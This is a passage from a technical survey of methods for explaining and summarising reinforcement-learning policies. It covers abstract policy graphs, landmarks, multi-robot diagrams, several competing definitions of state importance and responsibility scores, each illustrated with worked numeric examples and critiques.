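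In experiments, the algorithm selected a quarter of the available concepts and was compared with random selection and two simple rules. When the concepts were always detected correctly, it scored higher than the best alternative in four of five tasks, by 159% in balancing a pole, 44% in dosing insulin for simulated diabetes patients, 28% in a grid with a locked door and 5% in a boxing game. It did poorly in the fifth, the video game Pong. It also recovered the 112 concepts that researchers had chosen by hand from 312 for classifying birds, but so did a rule that picks the concepts whose values vary most.

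A quarter of the concepts can still be a lot. For pole balancing it is three, which give at most eight combinations, so the whole policy fits in a small table. For Pong it is 57. The tested policies also use a neural network to choose actions from the concepts, so a reader who understands every concept still can't see how the policy combines them. A decision tree over the chosen concepts would show this, but it would lower the policy's value somewhat further.

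### Variables the reader cannot observe

A short tree is of little use if the reader can't answer its first question. Petrik and Luss describe an online shop where the best recommendation depends on the type of customer. The full policy is easy to compute, but the shop doesn't know the type of a visitor who has viewed only two pages. A tree with a single test on customer type would be easy to read, but the shop couldn't follow it for such a visitor.

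Petrik and Luss first decide which variables the policy may use, then find the best policy within that limit. In the shop, the recommendation may depend only on the product on display. The model still includes the customer types, because recommendations change which customers end up on which page. They report that this improved on several practical benchmarks with data from a European tour operator. If surveys were too expensive, fisheries managers could likewise keep abalone density in the model but leave it out of the policy. The price of interpretability would then measure how much value they lose by not knowing the density.

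Decision trees work less well when people can measure the variables only imperfectly. In the pole-balancing task, Raman and colleagues' image-based detectors were only about 85% accurate, mainly because velocity is hard to judge from images. A reader using a tree that tests velocity would sometimes take the wrong branch, so a longer tree with more reliable tests might work better.

Readers may also object to a variable even when they can observe it. The hypertension model records each patient's race, which affects the output of the risk calculator used to set its transition probabilities, and Garcia and colleagues warn that biases in that calculator could carry over into treatment. A doctor might refuse to follow a tree that uses race. The modeller can exclude race from the tree and calculate the loss, but the calculation would use the same risk estimates the doctor distrusts.

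## Drawing a policy as a graph of abstract states

A decision tree shows which action a policy takes in each group of states, but not where the system goes next. Azeem and colleagues had to work out that their rover was going in circles, because the rules didn't show it. A policy graph shows this kind of circling as a loop of arrows. The full graph has a node for every state, so the modeller has to group states here too, but for a different purpose than in a K-MDP.

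### A chain with no choices left in it

A K-MDP keeps every action in every group because it still has to be solved. A summary of a finished policy needs only the actions that the policy takes. Keeping only those actions leaves a Markov chain, which consists of states and the probabilities of moving between them. Topin and Veloso (2019) draw this distinction in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. The groupings that Li and colleagues classified produce a smaller decision problem, usually before or during learning, whereas Topin and Veloso build a chain after learning has finished.

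Fixing the policy shrinks the model before the modeller merges any states. For the otters, it removes three of the four actions in every state, and so three quarters of the possible transition probabilities. The modeller can also drop states that the policy never reaches from a known start.

A poor grouping in a chain leads the reader to make wrong predictions. Nobody computes a new policy from the chain, so no value is lost and the modeller can't use the gap to judge the grouping. A chain also can't show what would happen if the manager chose another action, because it includes only the policy's actions.

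### Abstract Policy Graphs

Topin and Veloso's method is for policies that software has learned by trial and error, which are often stored in a neural network and cannot be printed as a table. The method needs the policy, an estimate of V for each state, a set of recorded transitions, and yes-or-no features that describe each state.

The program discards every recorded transition whose action differs from the one the present policy would take, and sorts the rest by action. In each group, it then calculates the importance of each feature f:

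I_f = (q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀ p₁)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group's states without and with the feature, and q₀ and q₁ are the average values of those states. Suppose the policy enforces anti-poaching in 100 recorded states. The 40 states without otters have an average value of 30, and the 60 with otters have an average value of 20. The importance of otters is then 10 × √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 4.9.

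The program finds the feature with the largest absolute importance across all groups, splits that group on that feature, and recalculates the importances in the two new groups. It stops when no absolute importance exceeds a tolerance ε. The probability on an arrow from one group to another is the share of the first group's recorded transitions that end in the second. Runs that finish go to a final node that leads only to itself.

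Ideally, a group would contain states from which the policy takes the same actions at every later step. Topin and Veloso use the value instead because it is already available and also depends on what happens later. But two states can have equal values for different reasons. Testing one feature at a time can also miss the effects of combinations of features. For example, if states are valuable when two features agree and worthless when they differ, the average value may be the same with and without either feature, so the method splits on neither.

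The splits also describe each group. In an example where a worker makes items from other items, one node contains all the states in which the worker has items 2 and 3, and the policy's action there is to make item 1. Item 1 requires those two parts, so a reader can check that the policy follows the recipe.

This works if the splitting starts from a single group of all states, as the paper's introduction describes, but the pseudocode starts from one group per action. Every state in the group for item 1 has the same value, so that group would never split, and the program would record no feature to explain why the worker makes item 1 in those states.

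Topin and Veloso tested the method on random versions of this problem. With 15 items, which give 32,768 states, it correctly classified features as relevant or irrelevant more than 93% of the time when given a tenth of the unfinished states, and 98.7% of the time when given 80%. As they increased the number of states from 32 to 1,073,741,824, the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items, although each extra item doubles the number of states. They infer that the size of a graph depends mainly on how many actions it takes to finish. Their choice of problems makes that result more likely, because they generated problems in which the worker needs about two actions per item.

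### Predicting two steps ahead

A chain with three abstract states and invented probabilities shows how to read such a graph. The policy is to enforce anti-poaching measures while the abalone population is low or recovering, and to control otters once it is high.

| This year | Low next year | Recovering next year | High next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Recovering | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
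| High | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

To find the chance that a low population is high in two years, the reader adds up the routes through each possible state next year:

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.2

The manager should therefore expect to be controlling otters in two years with probability 0.2.

Suppose "recovering" covers two densities with equally many recorded transitions. A population moves to "high" with probability 0.1 from the lower density and 0.9 from the upper one, so the graph shows the average, 0.5. If a population that leaves "low" always arrives at the lower density, its true chance of going from "low" through "recovering" to "high" is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Every number in the graph is a correct average, but the graph gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, five times too high, because of the loss of the Markov property described earlier.

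As in a K-MDP, the average depends on the weight given to each density, and here the weights come from the records. Topin and Veloso allow records from training, when the software was following earlier policies. Discarding the transitions with outdated actions doesn't correct for how often the software visited each state under those policies.

In their tests, predictions of later actions were consistently correct in problems without randomness, but otherwise became gradually less accurate the further ahead they predicted. They attribute the decline to averaging and consider the Markov assumption reasonable. Their conclusion is fair for these problems, but the otter example shows that one badly mixed group can make a particular prediction wrong.

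### Clusters with labels, and labels that make the clusters

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists nine methods that imitate a learned policy with a graph. Five of them compute abstract states. Topin and Veloso's method uses feature importance, another uses clustering, and three use predicates written by hand in advance, each of which is true or false of a given state.

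McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022) use clustering in *CAPS*. They argue that readers can interpret only the shape of Topin and Veloso's graphs, because the nodes have no labels in ordinary language. They record fewer than 500 steps of the policy running and group them by state, action and value. To form the groups, their program scatters artificial points evenly among the real ones and grows a decision tree to separate the two. Leaves where real points are concentrated become clusters, and cutting the tree higher up gives fewer, larger clusters.

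The program chooses the height with the lowest sum of three penalties: one for errors in predicting a group's value from the groups that follow it, one for groups that mix several actions, and one for each node. The printed formula for the predicted value leaves out the immediate reward, so even a perfect graph incurs a penalty if steps have nonzero rewards.

CAPS uses the user's predicates, such as "the car is moving fast", only after clustering, to label the nodes. It includes a predicate in a node's label if the predicate holds in more than a set share of the group's states. An earlier method by Hayes and Shah required a predicate to hold in every state. For one group of states in a pole-balancing task, that method produced no description, while CAPS described the pole as upright and the cart as "either on the left or in the middle" and moving "either left or right". This is only a modest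 improvement, since "either left or right" rules out only a cart at rest.

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use predicates to form the nodes themselves. Two states share a node if every predicate has the same value in both. Every label is therefore exact, but omitting a predicate does more harm than in CAPS, where it makes a label less informative without changing the arrows. Here it merges states that may behave differently, and so changes the probabilities on the arrows.

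### Landmarks that every successful run passes

*TLdR* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2020) summarises a policy by its landmarks, which are facts that become true at some point in every run that reaches the goal. For a journey from home to a flight, its example lists a station, the airport shuttle station, the airport, gate 10 and boarding. The traveller may not need to know how the policy handles each late train.

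The landmarks of a policy can differ from those of the problem. Being in a taxi is a landmark of a policy that always uses one, but not of the problem if the traveller could also take a train. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) defines landmarks over every policy, so its landmarks are those of the problem and don't depend on which policy the traveller chooses.

An arrow between landmarks shows their order but not a probability. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* distinguishes a natural ordering, in which one fact is true at some time before another, from a necessary ordering, in which it is true at the step immediately before. Sreedharan and colleagues' arrows guarantee only a natural ordering, so an arrow from the station to the airport doesn't mean that a single journey connects them.

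To find the landmarks of a policy, a program lists every state the policy can reach and builds a simplified planning problem with one action per state. Each action is available once all the facts of its state are true. It makes true every new fact that any outcome of the policy's real action could bring about, and it never makes a fact false. Every real run has a counterpart in the simplified problem, which also allows some impossible runs. If every plan that reaches the goal in the simplified problem includes a fact, every successful real run must include it too, so the fact is a landmark. The program may miss some landmarks, because an impossible plan may avoid a fact that every successful real run needs.

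Sreedharan and colleagues tried this on four standard planning problems, using four or five instances of each. The table gives averages and leaves out facts that belong to the start or the goal.

| Problem | Reachable states | Landmarks of the policy | Landmarks of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding blocks | 104.8 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Elevator | 13.2 | 7 | 4 |
| Driving with spare tyres | 13.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
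| Driving with spare tyres, triangular map | 3,973 | 6.25 | 0 |

The benefit is clearest on the triangular map, where no fact is common to all policies, but about six facts are common to all successful runs of the chosen policy. The elevator summary is more than half as long as the list of states. When chance plays little part, almost every step becomes a landmark, and Sreedharan and colleagues advise starting with the landmarks of the problem in that case.

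Landmarks also require a goal. The otter problem has none, because management continues indefinitely, so the modeller would have to declare one, such as the recovery of both species.

### Doors between rooms

Grouping states by action can put distant states together. In a grid of four rooms connected by doors, the squares where a policy moves up are scattered over several rooms. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) instead groups squares connected by routes the policy is likely to take. On this grid, the groups roughly match the rooms, although the program has no map of the walls.

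The program gives each possible move a length of −log p, where p is its probability under the policy. Adding these lengths is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest route is the most likely one. Two moves with probability 0.9 each have a combined probability of 0.81, so together they are shorter than one move with probability 0.5. The program then clusters states with likely routes between them. It also favours placing a state in a group if many of the likeliest routes out of that group pass through that state.

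Within each group, the program picks strategic states, which lie on many of the most likely routes to other groups. It penalises picking two that are close together. In the four rooms, the strategic states are the doors, and the explanation is that the policy heads for the door leading towards the goal. This gives the reader an intermediate aim, but a group no longer corresponds to a single action, so the reader can't tell from the group which way to move on a given square.

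For large problems, Luss and colleagues consider only states within a fixed number of moves of the current one. Each explanation then covers what the policy is about to do from that state, so someone who wants an overview of the whole policy needs many of them.

| Method | What a node contains | What an arrow means | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract Policy Graphs | States with the same action and similar values | Probability of the next group | Yes-or-no features, values, recorded transitions |
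| CAPS | Clusters of similar recorded states | An action and the probability of the next group | Statements for the labels, sorted by which exclude each other |
| Predicate graphs | States with the same answers to every predicate | A joint action and the probability of the next group | The predicates |
| Landmarks | A fact that all successful runs share | One fact comes before another | A full model, a start and a goal |
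| Strategic states | States connected by likely routes | No arrows; marked states show the likely ways out | The number of groups, and a range if the problem is large |

### Three robots, 63 states

Boggess and colleagues' 2022 method is for several robots following one joint policy. In their example, a drone and two ground robots have to rescue a victim, remove an obstacle and put out a fire. The rescue requires the drone and one ground robot, and removing the obstacle requires both ground robots. For each robot, six predicates record whether it has detected or completed each task. The three robots together have 18 true-or-false values, which allow 262,144 combinations. Only 63 occurred under the trained policy, but 577 transitions connected them. Boggess and colleagues judged a graph with hundreds of states and transitions too complex for people.

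They reduced it in two steps. A program first finds the most probable path from the start to a state where all tasks are complete, using the same logarithms as Luss and colleagues. This path has eight states. The program then keeps only the moments when a robot completes a task. The result is a chart with a row for each robot and three columns: the drone and the second ground robot rescue the victim, both ground robots remove the obstacle, and the drone fights the fire.

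The chart is easy to read but doesn't show how typical the path is. A path with eight states has seven transitions. If each had a probability of 0.8, the path would occur in only 21% of runs. The most probable path may not show the most common order of tasks. Suppose three paths with a probability of 0.2 each complete the tasks in one order, and one path with a probability of 0.3 completes them in another. The chart would show the second order, although the first is twice as common. Adding up the probabilities of all paths with the same order would show which order is most common.

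### Robots that don't share a clock

In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026), each robot has its own policy and sees only nearby squares. There is no shared record of time, so it may be impossible to tell which of two robots finished its task first. The paper represents a run as a Hasse diagram, a standard way to draw items that are only partly ordered. Each node shows a task and the robots that completed it, and an arrow means that one task must come before another.

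The program goes through each robot's list of completed tasks. For each task, it creates a node or, if the task already has one, adds the robot to it. It then draws an arrow to that node from the robot's previous task. Suppose robot 1 completes tasks A and C, robot 2 completes A, B and C, and robot 3 completes D. The program draws an arrow from A to C for robot 1, and arrows from A to B and from B to C for robot 2. Finally, it deletes the arrow from A to C, because the route through B already implies that order. Task D has no arrow to or from the others, so it may have come before, between or after them.

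Boggess and colleagues prove that these diagrams are correct and complete for the run each one shows. No path in a diagram contradicts the order in which a robot did its tasks, and every robot's full list of tasks appears along some path.

They also use the diagrams to answer questions such as when robots 2 and 4 complete task C. The answer separates tasks that must come first from tasks that may have to come first, because the diagrams leave the order of the latter open. This avoids inventing an order, but it can make the answers uninformative. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, the answers contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones.

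For nine search-and-rescue robots with seven tasks, a diagram had 8 nodes on average, compared with 534 in total for separate policy graphs of each robot. This comparison favours the diagrams, because each covers one run while the 534 nodes cover 100. The 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, with about 800 nodes in total. Boggess and colleagues suggest showing readers the most frequent diagrams, and used the top three in their test with readers. In this setting every diagram occurred once, so any three would be equally frequent and together represent 3% of the runs.

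### Behaviour that never makes it into the drawing

A graph built from samples leaves out behaviour that didn't occur in them, and a safety reviewer may care about that behaviour. If an event has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring at each step, independently of the others, a sample of 500 steps has a 61% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 steps. Boggess and colleagues call their 2022 graph "sound" because every transition in it matches at least one recorded decision, but a sound graph can still lack transitions that the policy would make.

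Collecting more samples solves only part of the problem, because the programs also filter out rare behaviour after recording it. Showing only the most probable path or the most frequent diagrams plainly leaves it out. CAPS can omit a statement from a label if it holds in only a few of the group's states. In Topin and Veloso's formula, the factor √(p₀ p₁) shrinks the importance of rare features. With the tolerance of 1 they used, a feature present in 1% of a group's states could change the average value by 10 without causing a split. Because the factor is never above a half, differences of up to twice the tolerance can remain even for common features, although Topin and Veloso describe the tolerance as a limit on how much changing a feature is expected to change the value.

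One reply is that a modeller with a full MDP doesn't have to sample, because the transition probabilities and the policy determine the whole chain. With 819 otter states, a computer can list every transition, however unlikely. The objection therefore applies mainly to learned policies in settings nobody has modelled. Sreedharan and colleagues take this approach, and their landmarks hold for rare successful runs as well as common ones. However, a landmark is something that all successful runs share, so landmarks can't show an unusual detour. They also don't cover runs that never reach the goal, and some of the test problems had dead ends.

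A summary can reasonably show only what usually happens if it is for a manager planning next year's work. But Topin and Veloso also propose using their graphs to check for loops and to verify that a policy ignores certain features, and a missing arrow or split in a graph built from a sample can't prove either. A modeller can reduce the risk of misreading by printing, beside each node, how many transitions it is based on and how much probability the drawing omits. A reviewer looking for dangerous exceptions would still need someone to search for those states deliberately and show them separately, even if they are too rare to include in the graph.

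## What makes a state important

A program that searches for dangerous exceptions, or for other states worth showing to a reader, needs a score to rank states by. Researchers call this score state importance, but define it in several incompatible ways. Four hypothetical states show how much the definitions differ. Suppose that a policy always takes the best action, every run succeeds, and no run visits a state more than once.

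| State | Share of runs that visit it | Action values |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 10 and 9 |
| B | 1% | 10 and −90 |
| C | 100% | 10 and 10 |
| D | 50% | 10, 9.9 and −90 |

### The cost of a wrong action

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, describe a program that summarises a software agent's behaviour by showing what it does in and around important states. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives their score as

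I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), with both taken over the actions available in s.

This is how much the worst possible mistake in s loses. B and D score 100, A scores 1 and C scores 0. In the toy abalone problem, a year of controlling otters loses 2 at low density and 1 at high density, so low density is the more important state.

The score depends on the worst available action, even if no one would consider taking it. If a modeller added "remove every otter" to the otter problem, the score could rise sharply in states with many otters. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes that the definition of importance varies between environments because the possible actions differ.

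*I Don't Think So* (2021), which compares pairs of agents, instead subtracts the second-highest action value from the highest, a variant it credits to Huber and colleagues. This measures how much the agent loses by making the smallest possible mistake. B still scores 100 and A still scores 1, but D drops to 0.1 because its second action is almost as good as its first. A high score means that every other action is much worse than the best one. However, a state with a low score can still be dangerous. If D's second action were also worth 10, D would score 0, the same as C, although its third action would still lose 100.

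Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action with the average. They call a state critical if

max Q(s, a) − (1/n) Σ Q(s, a) > t,

where n is the number of actions and t is a threshold that the modeller sets. The left-hand side is the expected cost of picking an action at random: 0.5 for A, 50 for B, 0 for C and 33.4 for D. With a threshold of 20, B and D are critical.

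An average depends on how finely the modeller divides the actions. If D had seven more actions worth 9.9 each, such as slightly different levels of anti-poaching enforcement, its score would fall from 33.4 to 10.1. D would no longer be critical, although the disastrous action would still be available.

Huang and colleagues also define critical states for policies that choose actions at random. A state is critical if the policy's choice there has low entropy, −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), which is zero when the policy always takes the same action in that state. This works only if the policy acts randomly where the choice matters little. An ordinary optimal policy can take a fixed action in each state, which would make every state critical, so Huang and colleagues trained their policies with an extra reward for randomness.

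The two definitions rank D differently. Suppose a policy picks each action with probability proportional to e^Q. The entropy is almost 0 in B, 0.58 in A, 0.692 in D and 0.693 in C. D is the second most critical state by action values, but by entropy it is almost indistinguishable from C, where the choice of action doesn't matter. Huang and colleagues found action values more reliable in practice, because a policy can appear random by exploiting quirks of its environment.

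A large difference between the action values in a state means that a mistake there would greatly reduce the expected return. Such a state may be one to avoid, and Luss and colleagues point out that it is not necessarily one to aim for, unlike the doors in their grid of rooms.

### Replacing the policy's choice with a default

Another approach is to ask what would happen if a simple default replaced the policy's decision. *Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) uses a random action as the default. Its score is the policy's value from the start of a run minus the value when the default replaces the policy's choice at one step.

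Scores that measure the loss from the start of a run give less weight to states that the policy rarely reaches. Without discounting, the score for each hypothetical state is the average loss from a random action multiplied by the share of runs that visit the state. That gives 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B, 0 for C and 16.7 for D. A and B tie because an average loss of 50 in one run out of 100 equals an average loss of 0.5 in every run, but a reviewer who worries about disasters would not treat them alike.

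An earlier paper, *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020), ranks states without estimating the loss. It simulates many runs, each time replacing the policy's action with the default in a random selection of states. A run passes if it meets a condition, such as earning more than a set reward. A state ranks high if runs that used the default there tended to fail and runs that kept the policy's action tended to pass. The technique comes from software testing, where it locates faulty lines of code by comparing failed tests with passed ones.

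One of the four formulas they combine works as follows when it is set up to measure importance. Suppose 100 runs visit a state, and half of them fail. The default replaced the policy's action in 40 of the 50 failed runs and 10 of the 50 passed runs, which are shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The score is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8, and a score of 0.5 would mean no association. (As printed, the formulas would rank a state highly when keeping the policy's action goes with failure. This is presumably a slip in the notation.)

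The pass mark affects the ranking. If any reward above zero is a pass, choosing the second action in A never turns a pass into a failure, so A looks as unimportant as C. The default action affects the ranking too. Pouget and colleagues note that in a task where a cart has to balance a pole, a default of always pushing right would make states with the pole leaning left seem more important than those with the pole leaning right. They avoided this by using the previous action as the default, which treats both sides equally.

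The ranking was tested by keeping the policy's own actions in the top-ranked states and using the default everywhere else. The table shows how much of the original policy had to be kept to recover 90% of its performance.

| Task | States kept, their ranking | States kept, random ranking | Steps that used the original policy, their ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 31% | 65% | 22% |
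| Finding a way through a wall | 49% | 99% | 76% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% |
| Demon Attack | 20% | 99% | 98% |

The ranking clearly finds states that matter for performance, but it often simplifies the policy less than the share of states it keeps would suggest. In Demon Attack, the shortened policy keeps a fifth of the states but still uses the original policy in 98% of steps, so it mainly discards decisions that rarely come up. In six of the 23 Atari games, no shortened policy recovered 90% of the original performance. McNamee and Chockler's ranking did about as well as this one on twenty grids with lava, and they recommend theirs because it directly measures the effect of a decision.

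Knowing how a policy behaves in its most important states may not show how good the policy is. In the pole-balancing task, 80% of the actions of a strong policy and a weak one were the same in the most important tenth of states. Pouget and colleagues suggest that training corrects the most important decisions first, so the policies differ mostly in lower-ranked states.

### What successful runs pass through

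Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015), in *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes*, define importance without action values. Theirs is the probability that a run visits s, given that it reaches a target:

Imp(s) = P(visit s | reach the target).

When engineers verify a system such as a communication protocol, the target may be an error. A policy that often reaches the error shows them how the system can fail. If 995 of 1,000 runs reach the target and five of those 995 pass through state q, the importance of q is 5/995, or about 0.5%.

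In the four-state example, every run succeeds, so A and C score 1, D scores 0.5 and B scores 0.01. C ties with A for the highest score, although every action in C is equally good.

Brázdil and colleagues use the score to build small decision trees. They simulate 10,000 runs that reach the target and copy each state's actions into the training data once for every run that visits it, so the tree fits common decisions well but may get rare ones wrong. For a protocol with 1.77 million states that controls access to shared resources, this produced a 17-node tree with no measurable loss. Counting each visited state only once gave 19 nodes, and when they also included runs that missed the target, they got no adequate tree. Most of the benefit in this case therefore came from ignoring unsuccessful runs, not from weighting states by how many runs visited them. The weighting helped more in a problem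 about an investor, where it reduced the tree from 37 nodes to 27.

One objection to this measure is that the initial state and the target always score 1, because every successful run passes through them. A program can leave those two out, but any other state that every successful run must cross also scores 1, even if no choice is made there. The measure describes the routes to success, so it is a poor guide to which decisions matter.

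Nor does a low score mean that a state is harmful. The chance of success after visiting s, divided by the overall chance of success, equals

(share of successful runs that visit s) / (share of all runs that visit s).

For B the ratio is 0.01/0.01 = 1, so visiting B leaves the chance of success unchanged. If 10% of all runs but only 2% of successful ones visited a state, the ratio would be 0.2, and runs through that state would succeed a fifth as often as runs overall.

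### An interval over all policies

The share of successful runs through a state depends on the policy. Kobialka, Pferscher and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based Explanations for Markov Decision Processes*, compute the range it can take. For a policy σ and a target t, they define

imp_σ(s) = P_σ(visit s and then reach t) / P_σ(reach t).

For a single policy, this is the same ratio that Brázdil and colleagues use. A state's score is then a pair of numbers, the lowest and highest values of this ratio over all policies that have some chance of reaching t. They also score whole paths, using the probability that a run follows the path and then succeeds.

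A small loan example contains the scores (1, 1), (0, 0) and (0.9, 1). A score of (1, 1) means that every successful run passes through the state or path under every policy. A state with this score is a landmark of the problem. A score of (0, 0) means that no successful run passes through the state or path, so anyone who wants the loan should avoid it. A score of (0.9, 1) means that at least 90% of successful runs pass through it under every policy, and all of them do under some policy.

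An ordinary planning algorithm can't find these bounds. Value iteration, the standard method for solving an MDP, repeatedly picks the action in each state that leads to the highest value. This works because a higher value in a later state never lowers the value of an earlier one. A ratio doesn't have this property. Suppose a run goes to one of two intermediate states, state 1 with probability 0.1 or state 2 with probability 0.9. From state 1 it succeeds with probability 0.1. In state 2, action a leads straight to success, while action b leads to state 1.

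If the policy takes a, the chance of success is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 0.91. Only 0.01 of that comes through state 1, so the importance of state 1 is 0.01/0.91, or about 0.01. If the policy takes b, every run goes through state 1, and the importance of state 1 rises to 1. But the chance of success from state 2 falls from 1 to 0.1. To find the maximum importance of state 1, an algorithm has to choose b in state 2, even though b makes success less likely.

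Kobialka and colleagues therefore write the whole problem as one optimisation. They make two copies of every state, one for runs that have already visited s and one for runs that haven't. The unknowns are the probability of each action and the probability of reaching the target from each copy. The equations multiply these unknowns together, which makes this a quadratic program. Extra constraints ensure that runs end. Without them, any probability of reaching the target would satisfy the equation for a state that leads only back to itself.

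The problem becomes easier if they consider only policies with the highest possible chance of success. The denominator of the ratio is then a constant, and the solver only has to minimise or maximise the numerator. They prove that a policy with one fixed action per state is enough in this case. Each action can then have a variable x that is 1 if the policy takes it and 0 otherwise, with constraints of the form

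p(s) ≤ Σ T(s, a, s′) p(s′) + (1 − x),

where p is the probability of reaching the target. If x is 1, the last term disappears and the constraint takes effect. If x is 0, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the constraint has no effect. This turns the quadratic program into a linear one with some whole-number variables.

Restricting the range to the best policies also changes the result. In the two-state example, these policies all take action a, so the range for state 1 shrinks from (0.01, 1) to (0.01, 0.01). The full range shows which states success could pass through under any policy, including bad ones.

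Kobialka and colleagues tested the method on five case studies. Three use records of real processes: one from a service that tests programming skills, and two from loan applications in data sets released in 2012 and 2017. The fourth uses Spotify listening sessions, and the fifth is an invented vaccination problem. The table gives average times in seconds for one bound, counting a run that hit the one-hour limit as 3,600 seconds.

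| Case study | States | Quadratic, all policies | Quadratic, best policies | Linear, best policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming tests | 64 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Loans, 2012 | 129 | 1,617 | 2.95 | 0.02 |
| Loans, 2017 | 158 | 23 | 2.66 | 0.07 |
| Vaccination, up to 8 people | 1,379 | Not run | 648 | 0.01 |
| Vaccination, up to 19 people | Not given | Not run | 1,754 | 0.05 |
| Music streaming, smallest model | About 5,000 | Not run | Not given | Mostly under an hour |

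(The state counts in the first three rows are half the number of bounds, since each state has two, and the music figure comes from a comparison with the loan models.) The linear version is fast except on the music models, where many states have very many outgoing transitions. For the music models, Kobialka and colleagues computed only the lower bound for ten sampled states per model, and up to 23 experiments timed out on the larger ones. The quadratic program over all policies, which computes the score as first defined, already failed to finish in 66 of 258 cases on the 2012 loan data.

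In a grid where an agent has to fetch a key and cross a river of lava, three squares are indispensable and the six lava squares score (0, 0). Almost all the other squares score (0, 1), which means only that the agent can succeed whether or not it visits them. Kobialka and colleagues say the scores are most informative when the two bounds are close together. Tasks with more ways to succeed will have fewer states with close bounds.

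For the 2012 loan data, Kobialka and colleagues list creating the application and accepting the offer among the indispensable states, and describe very long calls about incomplete information as detrimental. "Detrimental" is too strong if it means only that the upper bound is low, because the calls could just be rare, like state B. Even if applications with such calls fail more often, the cause may be the missing documents rather than the calls. Kobialka and colleagues plan to test whether the scores help users but have not yet done so.

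### Dividing responsibility among states

Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann (2024), in *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems*, ask which states have the power to prevent an outcome that must never happen. Their models have states and possible transitions but no probabilities or rewards. Each state belongs to one actor, who controls the choices made there. A group of actors is winning if it can rule out the bad outcome whatever the other actors do.

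An actor's responsibility is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much a player contributes to a group's success. Let γ(G) be 1 if the group G is winning and 0 otherwise. With n actors, the responsibility of actor i is

The formula is Σ [ |G|! (n − |G| − 1)! / n! ] × [ γ(G with i) − γ(G) ], where the sum is over all groups G that don't contain i.

This is the probability that the group becomes winning when actor i joins, if the actors join one at a time in random order.

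In the paper's example, Alice, Bob and Charlie control the switches outside a station, and a train must not reach a closed platform. Alice can send it to the open platform alone, while Bob and Charlie can do so only together. Each person's responsibility is the fraction of the six possible joining orders in which they complete a group that can send the train to the open platform. Bob does this in one order (Charlie, Bob, Alice), Charlie in one (Bob, Charlie, Alice) and Alice in the other four, so Alice's responsibility is 2/3 and the others have 1/6 each.

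Baier and colleagues call this forward responsibility, because it covers everything that could happen. Backward responsibility concerns one run that went wrong. If the train reached the closed platform, every switch on its route stays as it was set, except those whose controllers are in the group being tested. The score then shows who could have prevented that accident. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) extends the backward version to other requirements, such as eventually reaching a given state.

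To apply forward responsibility to the four hypothetical states, suppose that an action worth −90 is a disaster, that each state is its own actor, and that no actor can keep the system from reaching B or D. Preventing the disaster then requires the right choice in both B and D, so each has a responsibility of 1/2, while A and C have none. Because the model has no probabilities, B scores as high as D even though runs visit D fifty times as often.

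Responsibility scores are hard to use outside the model that produced them. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) warns against comparing them across runs or models, and *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) says that a score may have no meaning beyond ranking events. Exact calculation over groups is also impractical when every state is an actor, since 819 otter states form 2^819 groups. Baier and colleagues can instead treat all states in which a variable has a given value as one actor. The states with no otters, for example, could then be one actor, whose score would be the responsibility of the whole group.

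### Explaining one recorded run

*Backward explanation via redefinition of predicates* (Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, 2024) scores how much each action in a recorded run mattered to a result. The reader states the result as a predicate d, such as "the agent has reached the goal". An action's importance is the probability that d holds k steps later if the agent takes that action, minus the average of that probability over the other available actions. The score lies between −1 and 1.

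Unlike the difference between the best and worst action values, this score depends on which action the policy took. A negative score means the alternatives would have done better on average, which can point to a mistake. With values instead of probabilities, the score would be 1 for A, 100 for B, 0 for C and about 50 for D. Huang and colleagues' score is (n − 1)/n times as large, because they include the best action in the average.

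Long runs are hard to analyse because the number of possible futures grows exponentially. With three possible outcomes per step, four steps allow 81 sequences and twelve allow 531,441. Saulières and colleagues therefore work backwards through short windows. Their program finds the most important action in the last few steps, then looks at the state just before it. It picks out features of that state sufficient to make the predicate d at least as likely, and these features become the new predicate for the preceding window.

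In one example, Bob works, shops, watches television, naps, eats, waters the plants and reads, and the reader asks why he isn't hungry. The most important action in the last four steps is eating. Just before he ate, Bob was hungry and had a full fridge, and those two features are enough to make eating possible, whatever his other circumstances. They form a new predicate, and shopping contributes most to it in the earlier window. The explanation is that Bob went shopping and then ate.

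They also applied the method to a game in which an agent crosses a slippery frozen lake. In the last window, the action at step 11 had the highest score for winning, 0.114. In the window before it, the action at step 9 scored 0.102 for reaching a state like the one at step 11. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because an action may help a lot with an intermediate aim that does little for the final one. In the third window, no score was above zero, so even the top-ranked action made no positive difference to that window's predicate.

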